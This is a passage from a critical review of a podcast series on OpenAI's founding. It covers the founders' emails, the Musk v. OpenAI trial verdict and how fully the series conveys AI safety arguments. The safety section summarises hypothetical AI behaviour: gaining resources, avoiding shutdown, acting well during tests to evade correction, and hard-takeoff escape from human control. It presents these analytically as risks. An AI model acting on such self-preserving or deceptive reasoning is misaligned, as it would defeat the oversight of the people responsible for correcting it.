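By 2017, then, none of the three treated the nonprofit structure as fixed. They may still have been committed to it in 2015, when they wrote it into OpenAI's founding certificate and only Musk is on record as having doubted it. Linebaugh's account is roughly that they meant the promise when they made it and dropped it when it became expensive to keep.

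### Was safety a motive?

The founders' idea of safety covered both the fear that one person or company would control AGI and the fear that AGI would escape everyone's control. The emails are much better evidence of the first fear.

"Honest Thoughts" is persuasive because Sutskever and Brockman sent it privately to Musk, one of their main donors, knowing they might lose him, which they did. Self-interest may have played some part, since they would have had little power in a company that Musk controlled, but in the same email they offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire. They also had a reason to talk about dictatorship, because Musk was already worried about Hassabis and the comparison was likely to move him. Even so, it is hard to see why they would have risked losing him if their worry was not real.

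The email cannot show what they believed in 2015, since they wrote that they had not seriously considered what success would mean until they had to during the negotiation. But the fear of one party controlling AI already appeared in the drafts of the 2015 announcement.

There is less evidence that the founders organised their work around the danger of AI escaping control. In a July 2017 email, Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to build "safe AGI": the best results in the field every year, more processors, more staff and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". The list did not include safety research. The closest topic in the email was a progress report on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a neural network, and he expected to solve that problem completely by the end of August.

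A defender of the founders could argue that reaching AGI first was their safety plan. Sutskever wrote that with enough money they had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born", and a careful laboratory might set better conditions than a careless one. But a founder who cared only about winning would have made the same list.

Brockman's January 2018 email is stronger evidence that he took the danger seriously. He wanted OpenAI to put more effort into safety instead of using it as a "fig leaf", as Musk had noticed other institutions doing. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. Yet he made these points under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's "biggest tool". It seems that safety motivated Brockman and that he also knew it was a useful justification.

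Musk's behaviour was less consistent. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports testimony that Joshua Achiam, then a young safety researcher and now OpenAI's chief futurist, warned Musk at a staff meeting that a race to AGI could be unsafe, and that Musk called him a "jackass".

The critics are right that rivalry was a motive, but the founders did not hide it. In the 2015 emails, Altman and Musk treated competing with Google as a way to reduce the danger from AI. Most of the evidence that they wanted personal control is from 2017. Their 2015 plan to hold a majority on the board is weak evidence, since founders of a new organisation often keep a majority.

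### The trial

Fortune (2026) reported that Musk, whose complaint had once contained 26 claims, dropped his fraud claims on the eve of the jury trial. The fraud claims came closest to the question of motive, because fraud depends on whether someone meant to deceive. He still accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of aiding the breach.

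Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* explains that the jury had to decide whether Musk gave to OpenAI for a specific purpose, which would create a charitable trust, or for its general support. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gave the example that a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease creates a trust, but an unrestricted gift generally does not. OpenAI said that Musk had attached no conditions to his money.

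Musk's description of the conditions on his gifts varied. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes a pretrial ruling in which Gonzalez Rogers noted his claim that he had attached "two fundamental terms", that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. Safety was not one of them, although at trial his side said it was part of the gifts' purpose. The open-source term is awkward for him because he had agreed in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open over time.

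All four founders testified. The jury heard Musk's account of his quarrel with Page, Altman's account of Google's lead, and evidence from Brockman's journal. Brockman testified that the mission was his first priority, but he had written in the journal about how he might make a billion dollars. His stake is now worth about $30 billion. The journal supports the critics' view that the founders had mixed motives, but it doesn't show which motive mattered most to Brockman when he joined.

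The jury heard less about the danger the founders said they feared. Gonzalez Rogers would not let Stuart Russell, a leading AI safety researcher, mention the risk of human extinction because she thought it would be prejudicial. Witnesses also had trouble remembering. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told jurors that witnesses had said between 150 and 200 times that they could not remember something, and that nearly all of them were on Musk's side. The emails are better evidence of what happened in 2015 than testimony given 11 years later.

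### The verdict and its legal ground

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had sued OpenAI on 5 August 2024. The limit for breach of charitable trust was three years, so that claim failed if he knew, or should have known, before 5 August 2021 that he could bring it. For unjust enrichment, which had a two-year limit, the cutoff was 5 August 2022. According to FindLaw, Musk said he had discovered the broken promises in 2022, when he concluded that OpenAI was operating as a for-profit business worth $20 billion. The defendants pointed to earlier signs, including a September 2020 tweet in which he wrote that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI.

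Because the jurors found that the claims were filed too late, the verdict form required them to skip the questions about fault, according to Exlitem. The claim against Microsoft failed along with the others. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once and said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it.

The decision on timing does not show why the founders started OpenAI. The jurors decided when Musk had enough information to sue, but not whether OpenAI had made or broken a promise. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes a post in which Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality". He is right that neither the judge nor the jury ruled on the merits.

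Even a ruling on the merits would have revealed little about the founders' motives, because the question was what conditions came with Musk's donations and whether OpenAI met them. Altman could have breached a trust in 2023 even if he was sincere in 2015, and if no trust existed, he could not have breached one even if he was insincere. The verdict weakens Musk's claim that he discovered the alleged breach late, which gives some support to OpenAI's claim that he sued for other reasons. Those reasons would explain Musk's motives in 2024, not the founders' motives in 2015.

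Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Other claims in the lawsuit were still open, so his lead lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to ask the court for permission to appeal before they were resolved. No filed appeal seems to have been reported since.

### OpenAI's present structure

OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Musk registered the same kind of company in 2017. The original nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business. After the verdict, University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* put Microsoft's share at 27% and the combined share of other investors and employees at 47%, leaving about a quarter for the Foundation. Microsoft and the Foundation now each own a little under a quarter. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares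 to the public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that the result was good for the charity because a foundation worth $200 billion can do far more for the mission than the original laboratory could. This is a serious answer to the charge of theft, but a weaker one to the worry about control that Sutskever and Brockman raised in 2017. Local News Matters found that the boards of the Foundation and the company were identical except for one person, so the Foundation's directors would mostly be overruling themselves if they ever had to overrule the company.

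## How well the series conveys the safety arguments

Linebaugh says OpenAI was built on a fear. The detailed argument for that fear was mostly in print before OpenAI existed. Listeners need at least an outline of this argument to judge whether the founders' safety promises made sense and what OpenAI put at risk by compromising them.

### The case for fearing AI in 2014 and 2015

The book that people in the field cited most was *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

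- Intelligence, in the sense of skill at finding ways to reach a goal, can serve almost any goal. A machine could be far cleverer than people and aim at nothing except making paperclips.
- Almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to gain resources and to avoid being switched off. It will make more paperclips with more money, materials and computing power, and none if someone shuts it down or changes its goal. Nobody has to program it to resist, and it does not have to hate anyone.
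- People cannot count on correcting a machine that is much more capable than they are. It might also behave well while it is still weak, because that would be the best way to avoid correction, so good behaviour in tests proves little.
- People therefore have to work out how to control such a machine before they build it.

A machine that could have almost any goal will not necessarily have a harmful one, which leaves a gap near the start of the argument. Bostrom's answer was that human values are very hard to specify, and that a machine has no reason to protect anything its goal leaves out. Someone who expects machines to learn human values easily in training can accept the rest of his reasoning without being very worried.

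In early 2015, a few months before he suggested the laboratory to Musk, Altman published two blog posts about his worries over superhuman machine intelligence. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he called it probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic. He thought an engineered virus was a more certain danger but less likely to kill everyone. He thought the most probable disaster was that a machine indifferent to people would wiped them out while pursuing something else, much as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any harm. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted.

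In his second post, Altman called for regulation that would monitor the companies doing this work and require safeguards, such as computers cut off from any network and human approval for each round of self-improvement. He wrote that the first superhuman machine should have rules against harming humanity and should do almost nothing except detect others like it. He admitted that nobody knew how to build in such rules and said intensive research should start at once, though he thought superhuman AI was probably decades away. He especially thanked Dario Amodei, who later joined OpenAI and then left to co-found Anthropic, for comments on the drafts.

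Neither post proposes giving the technology away. Altman wrote that companies should not have to disclose how their systems worked, and he pointed out that governments had previously classified privately developed knowledge that endangered many lives, such as SILEX, a method of enriching uranium. The openness that OpenAI announced that December therefore fits badly with his argument about danger. He seems to have known this, since his June plan for Musk, in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, includes "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't".

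### The dispute over openness

Alexander published the best-known objection six days after OpenAI's announcement. He asked readers to imagine people in the 1920s who feared that one country would monopolise the atomic bomb. They discover a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, although the slightest mistake in assembly will blow up half the planet, and they post the instructions to every household. No country can then monopolise the bomb, but the world is soon destroyed.

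Alexander thought the founders were worrying about the wrong villain. He wrote that if anyone could control the first superintelligence, even Levy's "Dr. Evil", that would be more than humanity had a right to expect. He was more afraid of a "Dr. Amoral", who means no harm but wants to finish first. His rival, "Dr. Good", spends years testing his AI before he switches it on. Dr. Amoral skips the tests, so he wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair because the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral, or anyone equally careless, can download it and switch it on without waiting for the tests.

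Whether that danger is worse than a monopoly depends on how fast AI improves and how easy it is to control. If progress is slow and control is easy, there will be many AIs of similar strength. Alexander agreed that OpenAI's plan "makes the most sense" in such a world, but he thought it reckless to count on either condition.

He raised the possibility of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human ability to far above it before anyone can react. He wrote that evolution took 20 million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from spears to nuclear weapons. Once researchers have the basic principles, they may only need to add computing power. He also pointed out that Google Maps, after years of testing by excellent engineers, still occasionally told people to drive off a cliff. Google can correct the program when that happens, but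 an AI more powerful than its makers might not let them correct it.

Alexander is less convincing on the founders' main fear, that someone would use AI to seize power. He argued that a government would notice a company growing dangerously strong and break it up, and that even if Google took over the world, this would be far less disastrous than extinction. Others took the concentration of power more seriously. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness, and wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of leaving the creation of AGI to a few. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied directly to Alexander. He wanted to turn public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects, and part of his reply was about how much computing power the first human-level AI would need. If only a few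 organisations have enough computers, published code is less useful both to careless individuals and to the ordinary people whom Altman and Musk hoped to empower.

The founders read Alexander's essay because Hassabis, the head of the laboratory they most feared, sent it to them. In January 2016 he emailed Musk to warn him about open-sourcing AI. He linked to the essay, said that openness was not "some sort of panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem", and asked for counter-arguments. His name was hidden in the emails first released, but it appears in a copy from the trial, in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Hassabis had his own reasons to object, since OpenAI was competing with him for researchers.

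Sutskever's reply summarises Alexander's essay fairly but offers no counter-argument: if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps "someone unscrupulous" with a huge amount of hardware to build the unsafe kind. By planning to become less open later, Sutskever concedes Alexander's point but postpones acting on it. The plan also relies on OpenAI knowing when to stop publishing. A hard takeoff might come with very little warning, and the dangerous disclosure might be the basic principles, which OpenAI would have published years earlier.

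A later essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, added that OpenAI did harm simply by being a credible competitor. It argued that a race increased whatever danger DeepMind posed, and that OpenAI's published results made it easier for less careful groups to join.

### What listeners hear about danger

Linebaugh is most specific about danger in episode 2, when she discusses GPT-3. She reports that people might use the model to generate disinformation, and that it sometimes gave convincing but wrong answers and could produce racist and sexist text. Subbiah describes checking whether the model associated certain professions with "he" or "she", and says it "definitely is biased".

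Linebaugh then recounts how an academic who studies religious beliefs gave GPT-3 the words "Two Muslims walked into a mosque" and asked it to continue. In the model's version, one man told the other that he looked "more like a terrorist than I do". When the academic tried two Christians walking into a church, the model wrote about an average Sunday morning when everyone was really happy. Linebaugh explains that most of the training text came from the internet and was full of human prejudice.

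This is good reporting. Listeners learn about an experiment, its result and the cause, and researchers could demonstrate the harm at the time. But this harm differs in kind from the one in Altman's blog posts, because a model that repeats prejudices from its training text is not resisting correction.

Two stories in Episode 2 could have helped explain the safety arguments. Linebaugh describes how Alec Radford, an early OpenAI employee, trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews to guess the next word. The model also learned to tell praise from complaint, although Radford had not labeled the reviews. Mann compares training GPT-3 to launching a rocket, because the team did not know what the model would be like until they "hit the launch button". Both stories resemble Altman's remark about programs that surprise their makers. If developers cannot predict what a system will learn, they cannot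 be sure it will learn only what they intended. Linebaugh instead uses the stories to explain why OpenAI decided to build bigger models.

She is vaguer about the staff who feared that Microsoft would sell products before enough safety testing. Nobody says what the tests would look for or what might happen if a product failed them. Mann says only that the team wanted Microsoft to know the "challenges" of deploying the technology. Listeners will probably think of bias and false answers, because they have just heard about those dangers, but some of the staff may have feared much worse.

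Linebaugh's most important omission is that OpenAI at first held GPT-2 back because it might be dangerous. She describes how impressed other researchers were with the model in 2019, but not this clear public case of OpenAI putting safety ahead of openness. She presents openness and safety as two principles that the Microsoft deal threatened together, and listeners don't learn from episode 2 or 4 that the two can conflict.

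Episode 4, The Wall Street Journal's *Behind Sam Altman's Firing*, describes the danger in more general terms. Linebaugh mentions that Toner's paper questioned whether OpenAI had released ChatGPT responsibly, but she doesn't explain what an irresponsible release would have involved. Near the end she refers to the "potential destruction that could come from AI". Another speaker, probably one of the Journal's reporters, continues, "That paranoia is baked into the whole industry."

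Neither episode explains how an AGI might escape human control. A listener learns that the founders were afraid, but not why.

### Whether a business series needed more

The series is business journalism, which partly explains the omission. The Journal's reporters found no sign that a dangerous discovery had led to Altman's firing, so a long digression on runaway machines might have misled listeners about why he lost his job. Reporters also have good reason to cover harms they can check rather than predictions about machines that do not exist yet. Within those limits, Linebaugh is fair to the people who worried. She presents the commitment to safety as sincere and lets Subbiah and Mann describe their concerns in their own words.

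But her thesis is that OpenAI's leaders compromised their ideals, and that is hard to judge without knowing what the ideals were for. If publishing research can put a dangerous technology in careless hands, OpenAI's retreat from openness may have been partly a precaution. The email in which Sutskever proposed the retreat came out only after the series had ended, but when the series came out, Alexander's essay had been public for eight years and the GPT-2 decision for more than four.

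The board's power to fire a successful chief executive also makes more sense if the directors might one day have to stop the company from releasing a system that its investors badly want to sell.

The word "paranoia" is a bigger problem than the omissions, because it implies that the fear was unreasonable before listeners have heard what the fear was. It may have been a loose word choice in conversation, and Linebaugh herself says "fear". Some well-informed people did think the fear was foolish. In 2016 Zuckerberg called Musk's warnings "hysterical" and said that machines would stay subservient "unless we really mess something up".

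By the time of the series, though, the heads of the leading laboratories had publicly endorsed the fear. In May 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Bove (2023) reported in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn that A.I. poses a 'risk of extinction'*. Hassabis and Sutskever signed it too, according to Futurism, whose writer found it laughable that Altman would warn about a technology he was doing so much to create. Although the signatures do not prove that the danger is real, they mean that anyone who calls the fear paranoia should give listeners a reason, and neither episode does.

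These criticisms apply only to episodes 2 and 4. Linebaugh may have given an explanation in episode 1, the natural place for one because it covers the founding. If she did, she does not remind listeners of it in episode 2 or 4, although she reminds them of the founding principles in both.

### Two later podcasts

*The Last Invention*, a 2025 series from the independent outlet Longview, explains much more. Its episode on OpenAI's founding, *Speedrun* (Mills, Warner and colleagues, 2025), reports that Altman had read Bostrom and had come to believe that irresponsibly made AI could end the human race. It also describes Amodei's worry that systems much smarter than people might develop their own goals and either oppose human ones or not care about them.

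The series also gives listeners a concrete reason to doubt that AI developers understand the systems they build. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In one game it made a move so strange that DeepMind's team thought it was a mistake, but the move turned out to be decisive. The team studied the system afterwards but could only partly explain the choice, because a neural network does not store its reasons in a form people can read.

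Mills and colleagues also discuss why people who feared AGI would try to build it, a question Linebaugh leaves open in episodes 2 and 4. They report several of Amodei's reasons. He argues that researchers cannot learn to make powerful systems safe without powerful systems to study, and that a safe model that performs badly will lose its users to a better, less safe one. He also argues that somebody will build the technology anyway, so a careful group should get there first. One guest objects that the people who gave the warnings are the ones who started the race. The hosts mention that OpenAI was supposed to be open source, but not the argument that this could be dangerous.

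Two episodes later, The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers* (2025) gives Nate Soares and Connor Leahy, who want to stop the development of superintelligence, most of an hour to make "the best case for the worst case scenario". The Last Invention has room for that because it is about the debate over AI, and it would be unfair to expect as much from four episodes about a company.

Bloomberg's *Foundering* is a closer match. It also comes from a business news organisation, and its episode on OpenAI's early years is only slightly longer than Linebaugh's episodes. In *Ilya Dreams of AGI*, Huet (2024) plays a recording in which Sutskever says AGI would not necessarily hate people. He compares its attitude to that of people who build a highway between two cities without asking the animals for permission. This conveys the point about indifference in a few sentences. Huet also quotes Altman's 2015 posts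 and covers the decision to hold back GPT-2, which Pieter Abbeel, an early OpenAI researcher, attributes to "great marketing or caution or combination of both".

Huet shows that a journalist can explain the fear without sharing it. She tells listeners that the danger is "totally theoretical" and that making your work sound important is a way to attract attention and money. Her listeners can judge better than Linebaugh's whether "paranoia" is the right word. However, she does not explain why an AGI would have goals of its own, or why its makers could not just turn it off.

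Her account of openness is also incomplete. She reads out Sutskever's email about becoming less open and concludes that OpenAI had never meant to share its science freely and kept up the appearance of openness to help with recruitment. Sutskever did mention recruitment, but she leaves out his opening sentence, about a hard takeoff and the danger of helping someone build an unsafe AI. That sentence gave the email's safety reason for secrecy, and OpenAI (2024) had also left it out when quoting the email in the main text of its reply to Musk.
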